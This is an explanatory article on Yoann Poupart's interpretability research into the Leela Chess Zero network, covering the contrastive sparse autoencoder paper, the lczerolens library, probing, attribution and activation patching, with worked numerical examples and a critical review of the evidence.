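# Yoann Poupart's interpretability research on chess-playing neural networks

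## Who Yoann Poupart is and how chess networks are studied

Yoann Poupart is a French researcher who studies what chess-playing neural networks represent internally. This work is part of interpretability, the field that tries to use the numbers inside a trained network to work out what information it holds and how that information shapes its output. Most of Poupart's chess research concerns Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Such engines play better than any human, but programmers didn't write their chess knowledge into them, and nobody can read it directly from the network.

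Poupart's wider aim is AI safety. A November 2023 post, summarised on Poupart's website, predicts that interpretability will be the best tool for monitoring and controlling AI systems. Chess is convenient for testing such tools because researchers can check what they think they have found in a network against the board. Poupart's published chess work is small and recent. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), a workshop paper, proposes a way to extract planning-related features without labels. Poupart has also written two software libraries, lczerolens for chess networks and a more general one presented in *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025).

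### Career and links to AI safety groups

Poupart completed a master's degree in complex systems at ENS de Lyon in August 2022, according to Poupart's CV, which dates from about spring 2024. The CV also lists a 2021 article on flocking matter in *Physical Review X* and a 2022 traineeship on the private information that Google Street View leaks. From January to September 2023, Poupart worked in Lyon as a machine-learning engineer at the software company Esker, mostly on running and fine-tuning large language models. Poupart also co-founded the company Blockloads in June 2023 and became its chief technology officer. In October 2023, Poupart began a visiting post at Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin, on planning in reinforcement-learning models, which learn by trial and reward.

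Poupart is now a PhD student at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of Sorbonne University in Paris, working on explainable multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in a shared environment. Poupart and Maudet's proposal, *Interpretability for Multi-Agent Systems Safety*, presents interpretability as a way to monitor and control several agents at once. The LIP6 affiliation appears on the TDHook paper of September 2025 and on an earlier paper by Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Poupart's undated About page gives September 2027 as the target for becoming a full-time entrepreneur. That would fit a three-year doctorate starting in autumn 2024, when Poupart published a post about deciding to do a PhD.

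Judging by the CV, Poupart first came into contact with organised AI safety in October 2022 at ML for Good, a bootcamp that the French group EffiSciences ran in Lyon. In 2023 Poupart took further courses, joined a hackathon at Meta on machine unlearning (making a trained model forget chosen data), and entered the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) with a project on the failure modes of predictive agents.

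Two more projects connect Poupart with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that runs weekend research sprints called Alignment Jams. *Visual Prompt Injection Detection* (Poupart and Kerboua, 2023) describes a 2023 hackathon project on instructions hidden in images and links to the Alignment Jam website. Apart's announcement of a May 2024 hackathon, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, quotes Poupart as a past participant. Poupart and Kerboua then led a project in Apart's fellowship programme, which mentors teams for three to six months. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* (Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues, 2024) describes its early results. All of these were courses, mentored projects or short events, and the CV lists no staff post at a safety organisation.

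### From position to move in Leela

Leela has two parts. A neural network takes a position and returns estimates about it. A tree search explores sequences of moves, using those estimates as a guide.

The network's input is a stack of 112 planes, each an 8 by 8 grid of numbers, much like a colour channel in a photograph. One plane, for example, has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Each board position takes thirteen planes, twelve for the six piece types on each side and one that marks repeated positions. The stack covers the current board and the seven before it, which takes 8 × 13 = 104 planes. The remaining eight describe the whole game, such as castling rights and the count of moves towards a fifty-move draw, and each has the same value on all 64 squares. When black is to move, the encoding flips the board, so the input always shows the position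 from the mover's side.

The planes enter a shared backbone, a long series of layers that every output depends on. In the networks Poupart studied for the 2024 paper, the backbone is a residual convolutional network, a design from image recognition. Its layers keep the 8-by-8 layout and produce a list of numbers, called an activation, for each square, so a researcher can draw the values on the board. Newer Leela networks instead have a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and treat each square as a token, as Poupart explains in a draft post, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024).

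Three sets of output layers, or heads, read the result of the backbone:

- The policy head scores 1,858 possible moves. The number comes from counting, for each starting square, every square that a queen (1,456 moves in all) or a knight (336) could reach on an empty board, and then adding 66 for promotions. Promotion to a knight needs no extra entries because it is the default. Only a few dozen of the 1,858 moves are legal in a typical position.
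- The value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% amount to a value of 0.3.
- The moves-left head estimates how much longer the game will last. The search can use it to prefer quick wins and slow losses. The size of this correction depends on how far the value lies beyond a set threshold, so it matters mainly in lopsided positions.

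Before each move, the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows a path of moves and replies until it reaches a position that is new to it. There the network supplies a fresh policy and value, and the search uses the value to update its averages along the path. At every step it picks the move with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N_a}$$

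Here $a$ is a move from the position that the search has reached. $Q_a$ is the average value the search has found so far after that move, $P_a$ is the policy head's probability for it, and $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $N_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of $N_a$ over all moves from the position. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. A move can therefore score well because its average value is high, or because the policy head gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

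Take an invented position with two legal moves, a quiet knight move and a rook sacrifice. The policy head gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose that each visit to the knight move returns a value of 0.1, while each visit to the sacrifice returns 0.5, because a strong attack follows. Set the constant to 1 and count an untried move as worth 0. The search spends its first three visits on the knight move, and then the scores change like this:

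| Visits so far (knight move, sacrifice) | Score of the knight move | Score of the sacrifice | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 1.73 / 4 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.3 × 1.73 / 1 = 0.52 | Sacrifice |
| 3, 1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 2 / 4 = 0.45 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 / 2 = 0.80 | Sacrifice |
| 3, 7 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 3.16 / 4 = 0.65 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.16 / 8 = 0.62 | Knight move |

After ten visits, the search has tried the knight move three times and the sacrifice seven times, the reverse of the network's first estimate. The engine plays the move with the most visits, so it sacrifices the rook.

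Leela's developers then train the network on the results of its own searches. They freeze the network while it plays against a copy of itself, then train the policy head to predict the search's visit counts and the value head to predict how the games ended. In the invented position, training would push the policy from 70–30 towards 30–70. The network's first estimate thus comes to include some of what the search had to discover by trying moves.

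This matters for any claim about "planning" in Leela. The search plainly explores future moves, but it is much less obvious whether the network does anything similar in a single pass, before any search. Poupart's draft post leaves out the search on the grounds that interpreting both together can be harder and the network alone is already an interesting challenge. The 2024 paper aims to interpret the network in combination with the search, but the sequences of moves it analyses come from the network's raw outputs, without visit counts, so its findings are in practice about the network.

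### Why researchers use chess

Chess players have names for many ideas, such as check, pin and passed pawn, and a short program can detect many of them from the board. A researcher can label ten thousand positions for check in seconds. When no simple rule works, as in judging which side is better, a strong engine can supply an answer.

Other researchers have used these advantages too. McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that AlphaZero's activations represent traditional concepts such as attacks and material advantage in linear form. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* applied similar methods to the network inside another superhuman engine.

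Leela's developers publish networks with many architectures and sizes, along with many training checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Poupart calls this collection a "drosophila" for interpretability researchers, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. In the 2024 paper, Poupart compared four checkpoints of one ten-layer network, with Elo ratings (the usual measure of playing strength) from 1893 to 4238. With most other projects, researchers would have to train the networks themselves before making that comparison.

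Researchers can use a chess engine to confirm that a rook is in danger in a given position, but not that a pattern of activation in that position represents danger to rooks rather than, say, rooks on open files. For that, they need a definition of what it means for a network to represent something, and methods for testing whether it does.

### Concepts, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

An activation with $n$ numbers is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a concept is usually defined as a direction in that space. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the network represents the concept. If one direction stands for "the king is in check", activations from positions with a check should lie far along it and activations from other positions should not. This definition assumes that networks store concepts as directions. Poupart calls this a strong hypothesis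 and cites support for it from language models, vision models and chess.

A linear probe looks for the direction of a concept that the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects labelled positions, runs them through the network, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a simple model to predict the label:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The weights $w$ give the direction, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Suppose a probe for check has the weights (1, 0, 2) and an offset of −1. For the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the sum is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the probe gives an 88% probability that the king is in check.

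The probe is simple because a large probe might work out from raw information about the pieces whether the king is in check, and its success would then reveal little about Leela. A linear probe's success is more plausibly due to the activations. But a probe can also pick up correlations in the data, so Poupart recommends controls, such as fitting the same probe to a network with random weights.

Probes find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active features, which it chooses from a large learned dictionary. Two research groups introduced SAEs for language models in 2023. In the simplest version, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

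$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and together the columns make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

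$$\text{loss}(h) = \sum_i (h_i - \hat{h}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ weights the second term against the first, so a higher value gives fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction.

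A two-dimensional example shows the penalty's effect. Suppose the activation (1, 1) occurs often. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly, using both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary that includes the diagonal direction, scaled to length 1, can also rebuild it exactly, using one feature at strength 1.41. The penalty is lower with the diagonal, so training tends to give a recurring pattern its own feature.

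Training can shrink this penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction. Poupart's 2024 paper prevents this by multiplying each strength by the length of the matching direction before adding up the products.

The features an SAE finds have no names, so the researcher names each one, usually by collecting the positions that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. A feature that responds most on squares where a rook stands undefended could reasonably be named "loose rook", but the name is a guess until somebody checks it on other positions.

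## Finding planning features without labels: the contrastive sparse autoencoder

A probe or an ordinary SAE takes one activation at a time, so it can only show what a network represents about one position, while a plan covers several. For example, a knight may retreat only because it can reach a better square two moves later, and a researcher who studies the position before the retreat has no direct way to connect the retreat with that square. In his 2024 paper, Poupart looks for the ideas behind such sequences by comparing positions from a better line of play with those from a worse one.

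The comparison comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), who studied "dynamic concepts" in AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. From a starting position, they compared the search's preferred line with weaker lines from the same search tree, which they picked by value estimate or visit count. They then used a linear model to look for a direction that separates activations on the preferred line from activations on the others. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they used puzzles to teach concepts from AlphaZero to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. All four improved, though Schut and colleagues call the result a small-scale proof of concept.

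Poupart's contrastive sparse autoencoder (CSAE) is meant to learn a dictionary of directions at once, whereas a linear probe finds only one.

### How Poupart built the pairs

Poupart took about 20,000 games from the archives of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, and removed the prescribed opening moves and everything before the twentieth half-move. He reports that this left 20 million positions, or 1,000 per game. That is several times the length of a normal game, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. The discrepancy matters little because the study used a random sample of 200,000 positions for training and 20,000 for testing.

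Each sampled position is the root of two kinds of rollout, one "optimal" and the other "suboptimal". To choose moves, Poupart scored them with a formula that needs no visit counts:

$$U(a) = \alpha V_a + \beta M_a + \gamma P_a$$

$V_a$ is the network's value after move $a$, $M_a$ is the correction from the moves-left head, and $P_a$ is the policy head's probability. Poupart tried various weights in matches against the policy head alone. On a scale where 0 is an even match, choosing by value alone averaged −0.55 over the four checkpoints. The best mix, with equal weight on value and policy, averaged −0.05. Poupart doesn't state the final setting in the paper, but the trained SAEs on the lczero-planning Hugging Face page are in a folder whose name ends in "policy", which suggests that the policy head alone chose the moves. For suboptimal rollouts, Poupart excluded the top move and sampled from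 the rest.

"Optimal" therefore means the move the network rates highest before any search. This is a weaker label than the one in the AlphaZero study, where the search had already examined the lines. If the policy head chose the moves, the rook sacrifice in the earlier invented example would count as suboptimal, even though it ranks first after search. In quiet positions, the second-ranked move may be just as good as the first.

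Poupart then ran the network on the root $s_0$ and on a position $t$ moves later in each rollout, and joined the activations end to end:

$$h^+ = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^+)], \qquad h^- = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^-)]$$

The plus sign marks the optimal rollout and the minus sign the suboptimal one. Each square of the board supplies its own sample.

### The contrastive loss

The CSAE encodes each joined activation into two groups of features. The c-features should capture what both lines have in common, mainly the root position, and the d-features should capture what differs. On top of the ordinary SAE loss, Poupart adds a contrastive loss, averaged over many pairs:

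$$\text{loss}_{\text{contrast}} = \sum_i |c_i^+ - c_i^-| + \sum_j |d_j^+ \, d_j^-|$$

The first sum grows when a c-feature has different strengths on the two lines. The second grows when a d-feature is active on both. Take a tiny dictionary with three c-features and two d-features:

- $c^+ = (2, 0, 1)$ and $c^- = (2, 0, 0.5)$, so the first sum is 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.
- $d^+ = (3, 0)$ and $d^- = (1, 2)$, so the second sum is 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3.

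The total is 3.5, and most of it comes from the first d-feature, which is active on both lines. If training switches that feature off on the suboptimal line, $d^-$ becomes (0, 2) and the total drops to 0.5.

Switching off every feature would bring this loss to zero, but then the CSAE couldn't rebuild the activations, so the ordinary loss would be large. Poupart adds another reconstruction term, which requires the c-features alone to rebuild the root's activation. This should lead the c-features to encode information about the root and leave the d-features to encode what happens afterwards.

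Nothing so far requires a d-feature to reflect the quality of play. If a pawn reaches e5 in one rollout and stays on its starting square in the other, a feature for "pawn on e5" would satisfy the contrastive loss perfectly, whichever rollout was better. Poupart therefore also trains a linear probe to predict from the d-features whether a sample comes from the optimal or the suboptimal rollout. The probe's score is the paper's main numerical evidence that the features are related to the quality of a plan.

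### What the trained dictionary contains

The paper's CSAE has 2,048 features, about 73 of which are active on an average sample. Its reconstruction has an R² of 0.81, meaning it accounts for 81% of the variation in the activations. The remaining 19% could include information that Leela uses to choose moves. Scores on the training and validation data are almost identical, so the reconstruction shows no sign of overfitting.

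The two groups of features turned out differently:

| Features | Active on under 0.1% of samples | Active on over 10% of samples | Probe precision | Probe recall | Probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-features | 153 | 58 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| d-features | 0 | 119 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| All | 153 | 177 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

Precision is the share of samples the probe labels "optimal" that are optimal. Recall is the share of optimal samples that the probe finds, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low. With equal numbers of optimal and suboptimal samples, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5. But a probe that labelled every sample "optimal" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than any in the table. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and on balanced data these precision and recall figures imply that the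 probe is right about 54% of the time with c-features, 57% with d-features and 58% with all of them. Poupart gives no margins of error.

Poupart writes in the text that the probe does better with c-features than with d-features, but the figures show the opposite. If the figures are right, the split has the intended effect, but only a small one. The c-features are meant to be the same on both lines, so the probe should do no better than chance with them, but it does slightly better.

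The scores may be low because the labels are noisy, because a single square holds too little information about the whole line, or because the CSAE loses relevant information when it compresses the activations. Fitting the same probe to the original activations would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Even a much higher score wouldn't show that the network plans. A weak move usually leads to a worse position, so the probe could be detecting the network's estimate of who is winning rather than a plan.

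### Naming the features

Poupart presents two features in detail and describes them as cherry-picked. For each, the evidence is a pair of boards from the 16 samples that activate it most.

One feature seems to concern protection. On one board it is active on the king, on a traditional safe square for the king, and on the path between them. On the other board the black king is under serious threat, and bringing the queen back might make it safe. The other feature seems to concern threats by rooks of either colour. On one board it marks a square from which a black rook could give check, and on the other a knight that a white rook should take. These readings are reasonable, but "good square for a rook to move to" fits both rook boards equally well. Two boards are too few to choose between the labels, and Poupart doesn't report how often either feature is active when there is no threat.

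Other features are unwanted. One mostly activates on the corner square a1, almost regardless of the position. Another is active on nearly every square in one particular rollout but inactive on an arbitrary board from elsewhere, so it works like a lookup table for a single sequence of moves. Poupart found that c-features in particular tend to concentrate on few rollouts. The board flip can also make the same feature look different for the two colours. Poupart suggests pairing black roots with later positions in which black is also to move.

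Because 2,048 features are too many to inspect by hand, Poupart also tried sorting them automatically into a tree of similar features. Grouping them by when and where they activate produced some clusters and many outliers, but the features' directions were no more alike within a cluster than between clusters. Poupart didn't name the clusters, so the tree helps with browsing the dictionary but doesn't explain the features in it.

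A related check groups the samples instead of the features, once by c-features and once by d-features, and uses entropy to measure how mixed each group is. Poupart found no clear difference between the two groupings. The table seems to contain an error, because it lists an entropy of 2.5 or more for the division into optimal and suboptimal samples, and entropy can't exceed 1 bit with only two categories. This column was probably swapped with the one for rollouts, where the values are about 0.6.

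### What reviewers asked for and what followed

Poupart presented the work at two workshops in 2024, one at the Reinforcement Learning Conference and one on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Poupart has published the ICML reviewers' main criticisms and a plan for addressing them, which is unusually open for a workshop paper.

| Criticism | Poupart's plan | What followed |
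|---|---|---|
| Too little detail on training, including which layers and settings | No specific item | Public data and trained SAEs, but no revised paper |
| No comparison with ordinary SAEs or other methods | Compare with ordinary SAEs and simple heuristics | A comparison with ordinary SAEs on the ICML poster |
| A few cherry-picked features, with no proof that they match chess concepts | Publish a more detailed analysis of the features | The poster shows only the rook-threat feature |
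| Clusters without labels or a clear use | Remove or rethink them | The poster leaves them out |
| Scores barely above chance, no statistical analysis, no link to play | Remove features and measure the effect, with a proper benchmark left for later | A removal test on the poster, no benchmark |

The removal test is the poster's most important addition, because the paper doesn't show that Leela's choice of move depends on any of the features. Poupart measured Leela's perplexity on chess puzzles from Lichess, which is low when the network gives the right moves a high probability. Poupart then replaced Leela's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, switched off one feature at a time, and recorded the change in perplexity and R². Switching off CSAE features had more effect on the puzzle moves, while switching off ordinary SAE features had more effect on the reconstruction.

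This is better evidence for the CSAE than the probe scores because it concerns what the network does. Poupart labels the effect on puzzle moves "planning impact", but a feature that only encodes the queen's position could also have a large effect on them. The poster shows the result as a density plot, without giving the average difference, and lists "shallow feature relevance analysis" among its limitations.

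Poupart seems to have stopped revising this work in mid-2024. As of January 2026, the public preprint still had only its original June 2024 version. The last upload of trained SAEs was around July 2024, and all three tabs of the online *Lczero Planning Demo* are marked "not up to date".

### Chess features in better-defined tests

Within months of the paper, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) published the kind of benchmark Poupart had left for later, but for a different type of network, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello, which had been trained only on written lists of moves, not board positions. The researchers used 1,000 games to find features that indicate a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. They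 then tried to reconstruct the boards of another 1,000 games from those features alone.

The best SAEs reached an F1 of 0.85 in chess and 0.95 in Othello. Linear probes reached 0.98 and 0.99, so the SAEs missed some of what the networks represent. SAEs trained on a network with random weights reached only 0.01 and 0.08, so the method doesn't find boards in just any network. Karvonen and colleagues also measured how well the best single feature matches each piece and square. The average was only 0.48 in chess, so the SAEs captured most of the information about the board, but often without a single feature for each fact.

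These scores aren't comparable with Poupart's 0.578, because locating a knight is much easier than judging a line of play. Poupart's study lacks three things that would put its score in context: a target that a program can check, a control with random weights, and a probe on the original activations as an upper reference. Karvonen and colleagues found a feature for rook threats against a queen and could report that its precision was above 0.95.

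A feature that predicts a concept with high precision can still be mislabeled. In written chess notation, a plus sign marks a check. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when White is in check but the plus sign is missing, almost none of the chess language model's features that normally predict check become active, and the model has nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that ignores the check. The features evidently depend heavily on the symbol, although a test against ordinary game records would have supported the label "check".

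The strongest later evidence on Leela itself comes from Lin, Jin and colleagues' *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They replaced the layers of a newer Leela network with sparse approximations, which imitate each layer's computation instead of only rebuilding its activations. They wrote a rule for each of about twenty features and checked it on the board. A feature for "own pawn can capture a piece" had 97% precision and 87% recall. A feature for an opposing queen's threat of immediate checkmate had 67% precision and 10% recall, so it misses most such threats. Another feature was active on the destination of the network's top-ranked move with 99% precision, which makes the alternative reading of Poupart's rook feature more plausible.

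Lin and colleagues also changed features and watched the move probabilities. In one position, White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. The move works because a bishop supports the queen from a distance. Strongly suppressing three features that carry information about the bishop cut the probability to 0.7%. Removing a feature for a white pawn that seems irrelevant to the checkmate raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low original probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. They cite Poupart's paper among approaches that "remain primarily static and local". That description is fair, but their own detailed example is a checkmate in one move, which is weak evidence about long plans.

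SAEs have had mixed results outside chess. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features beat vocabulary-based models at searching text, across languages and on unfamiliar subjects. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) applied SAEs to a small reinforcement-learning network and found interpretable features alongside many that never activate, much like Poupart's 153 nearly dead features. An abstract on Mila's page for Shruti Joshi reports controlled experiments in which SAE dictionaries "point in substantially wrong directions", even though a good dictionary would have solved the task.

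When an SAE is trained on pairs of activations, the training penalty as well as the network can affect whether it finds features exclusive to one member of a pair. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers SAEs trained on pairs from a language model, including pairs from different layers and from different stages of training, and two of the training methods produced no such features. Poupart's contrastive loss forces the d-features apart, so their separation is not evidence that Leela represents the two lines separately.

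The choice of label might be easier to improve. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses an SAE with 2,048 features, the same number as Poupart's, to look for features associated with success or failure in 500 rollouts by robot-control models. It labels each rollout by its outcome. In chess, the label for each line could similarly come from a strong engine's long search instead of the network's own first preference.

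Poupart would also need to train the CSAE more than once. The CSAE paper reports on a single dictionary. *Archetypal SAE*, a February 2025 paper, found SAEs for vision models "highly unstable". If the rook-threat feature did not reappear in a second run on the same data, it would be hard to treat it as a property of Leela.

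## Testing trained networks with attribution, probes and interventions

The CSAE produces features that the researcher must then interpret. Other methods start from a specific question about a trained network, such as which pieces raised its evaluation, or whether its choice of move depends on information stored at one square. Poupart's main contribution in this area is software for applying these methods to Leela, and the most informative results so far come from other researchers.

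### What lczerolens does

Leela's developers distribute their networks in a file format of their own, which general interpretability tools can't open. lczerolens' *Convert Official Weights* shows how to turn such a file into ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks. The library then turns the ONNX file into a model in PyTorch, the Python framework on which most interpretability tools run. Users can also download networks that Poupart has already converted. From there, an experiment goes as follows:

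1. The researcher enters a position, and lczerolens encodes it as the 112 input planes.
2. The network runs and returns each head's output under its own name. The library translates the 1,858 policy entries into moves and can pick out the legal ones.
3. With a second library, such as TDHook, the researcher records what a chosen layer produces during the run, or overwrites it.
4. lczerolens draws the resulting numbers on a chessboard, taking account of the flip when Black is to move.

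In lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps*, Poupart records the attention weights of a 15-layer Leela transformer. These weights set how much information each square takes from every other square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, each with its own 64 by 64 table of weights.

Early versions of lczerolens had more built-in analysis tools. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lczerolens* lists probing and SAEs as additions in version 0.1.2, and PyPI's *lczerolens* describes a built-in tool for relevance heatmaps in version 0.2.0. These versions used PyTorch hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer runs. For version 0.3.0, Poupart rewrote the library on top of nnsight, a package for reading and changing activations, and added activation patching.

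Version 0.4.0 (2026) reduced the main module of lczerolens to two classes, one for boards and one for models. Users now bring their own analysis library, and the *Getting Started* guide suggests TDHook, nnsight, Captum or Zennit. By September 2026, Poupart was presenting lczerolens as a tool for "lc0 interoperability and chess-decision analysis".

The tutorials are less finished than the code. lczerolens' *Tutorials* lists guides to look-ahead, piece values and SAE training, but the *Getting Started* page has a warning that they are "not yet stable nor fully functional". The piece-value tutorial has working code and a table of results. lczerolens' *Automated Interpretability* was a stub that loaded a strong and a weak network and ended with a note to complete the tutorial.

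### Attribution by gradients and by relevance

Attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input rises slightly. Suppose an input plane marks a pawn on e4 with a 1, and the gradient of the value output there is 0.2. Raising the 1 to 1.01 would raise the value by about 0.002. But in a real position that input is always 0 or 1, and changing it to 0 by removing the pawn could change the value by much more or much less than 0.2.

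Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI, where Poupart later held the visiting post, introduced it in 2015 with colleagues in Berlin and Oslo. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* gives its central principle as conservation: relevance moves between units, but the total stays the same. The basic rule is

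$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed.

Take an invented network with three inputs, all equal to 1: an own rook, an own pawn and an opposing knight. It has two hidden units and one output:

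- $h_1$ = 3 × rook + 1 × pawn = 4
- $h_2$ = 3 × pawn − 1 × knight = 2
- output = $h_1$ + 0.5 × $h_2$ = 5

Of the output's 5 points, 4 came through $h_1$ and 1 through $h_2$. The rook gets 3 of the 4 points from $h_1$ and the pawn gets 1. The pawn and the knight split the point from $h_2$ in the ratio 3 to −1, so the pawn gets 1.5 and the knight gets −0.5. A common variant, the z-plus rule, counts only positive contributions and gives all of that point to the pawn.

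| Input | Basic rule | z-plus rule |
|---|---|---|
| Own rook | 3 | 3 |
| Own pawn | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Opposing knight | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Both rules conserve the total, but the knight matters under only one of them. A relevance heatmap therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as the network. In a network this simple, the basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient.

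In January 2024, Poupart published an article that explains LRP and illustrates it on an AlphaZero-style network trained to play Othello, but doesn't test whether the heatmaps are right. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* comes closer to such a test by comparing several heatmap methods on a network for the board game Breakthrough. The more applicable methods gave some insight into which pieces mattered.

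Poupart's most concrete attribution result is in lczerolens' *Piece Value Estimation Using LRP*. Despite the title, the code uses plain gradients. It takes 512 positions and computes the gradient of the value (win probability minus loss probability) at every occupied square. It then averages the gradients by piece type, subtracts the opponent's average from the mover's, and rescales so that a pawn is worth 1. The two networks used have 4508 and 1876 in their names, apparently their Elo ratings.

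| Piece | Traditional value | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 2.87 | 1.20 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| Rook | 5 | 4.45 | 1.77 |
| Queen | 9 | 6.68 | 1.65 |

The weak network's gradients give piece values close to those beginners learn, while the strong network's seem to put a queen below a rook. That ranking isn't credible for a superhuman engine, so the gradient is probably a poor measure of how far the strong network's evaluation would drop if a piece were removed. An unusually large gradient for pawns can't fully explain the result, because the queen also scores only 1.4 times as much as the knight in the strong network, compared with 2.3 times in the weak one. Deleting pieces from the same 512 boards and measuring the drop in value would settle the question, but the tutorial gives only the gradient results, in a table and a bar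 chart.

Attention maps are another kind of attribution. For *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games* (2024), Poupart fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 for 12 hours on games the engine Stockfish played against itself, training it to predict the next move from a written description of the board. Poupart also built a viewer that projects the model's attention onto the board. The text format made the attention harder to interpret, because a knight and a bishop side by side can merge into one token, and a head that seems to detect knights responded only to such pairs. In one game, the model pushed its c-pawn and missed a threat from the white queen, while most heads in the last layer attended to the pawn on e5. Poupart uses this blunder to show that attention explains little, since it reveals where a head reads from but not what the head does with the information.

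### Reading known concepts from activations

Most probing of chess networks follows the precedent of DeepMind's AlphaZero study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). McGrath and colleagues treat probing as a first step because they reason that further investigation would probably not be useful if nothing in the network corresponded to human concepts. Researchers can also fit probes at different layers and training checkpoints to see where and when a concept such as check becomes detectable.

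A probe's accuracy may depend on which layer it reads. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Their probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50–65% in layer 15 of 18. Accuracy also fell when they fitted probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. For knight outposts, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

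Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later layers drift towards "alien" representations and that it relies on memorised patterns, but their results also fit a milder interpretation. The late layers have to produce a move, so the network may have already used the concept by then and no longer keep it in a form that probes can read. The drop on Chess960 could be due to the probes, which were not trained on such positions, as much as to the network. The Chess960 set also has only 40 positions per concept, so probes fitted on it alone had little training data.

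### Activation patching and look-ahead in Leela

A probe can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether the network does. The researcher runs the network on an original position and on a slightly altered one, then repeats the original run with one activation copied in from the altered run. If the best move loses much of its probability, the output depended on something in the replaced activation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, Poupart also explains the reverse procedure, which copies an original activation into the altered run to test whether it is enough to restore the original output.

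Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used patching to test whether Leela's network looks ahead without its tree search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice before any piece has moved.

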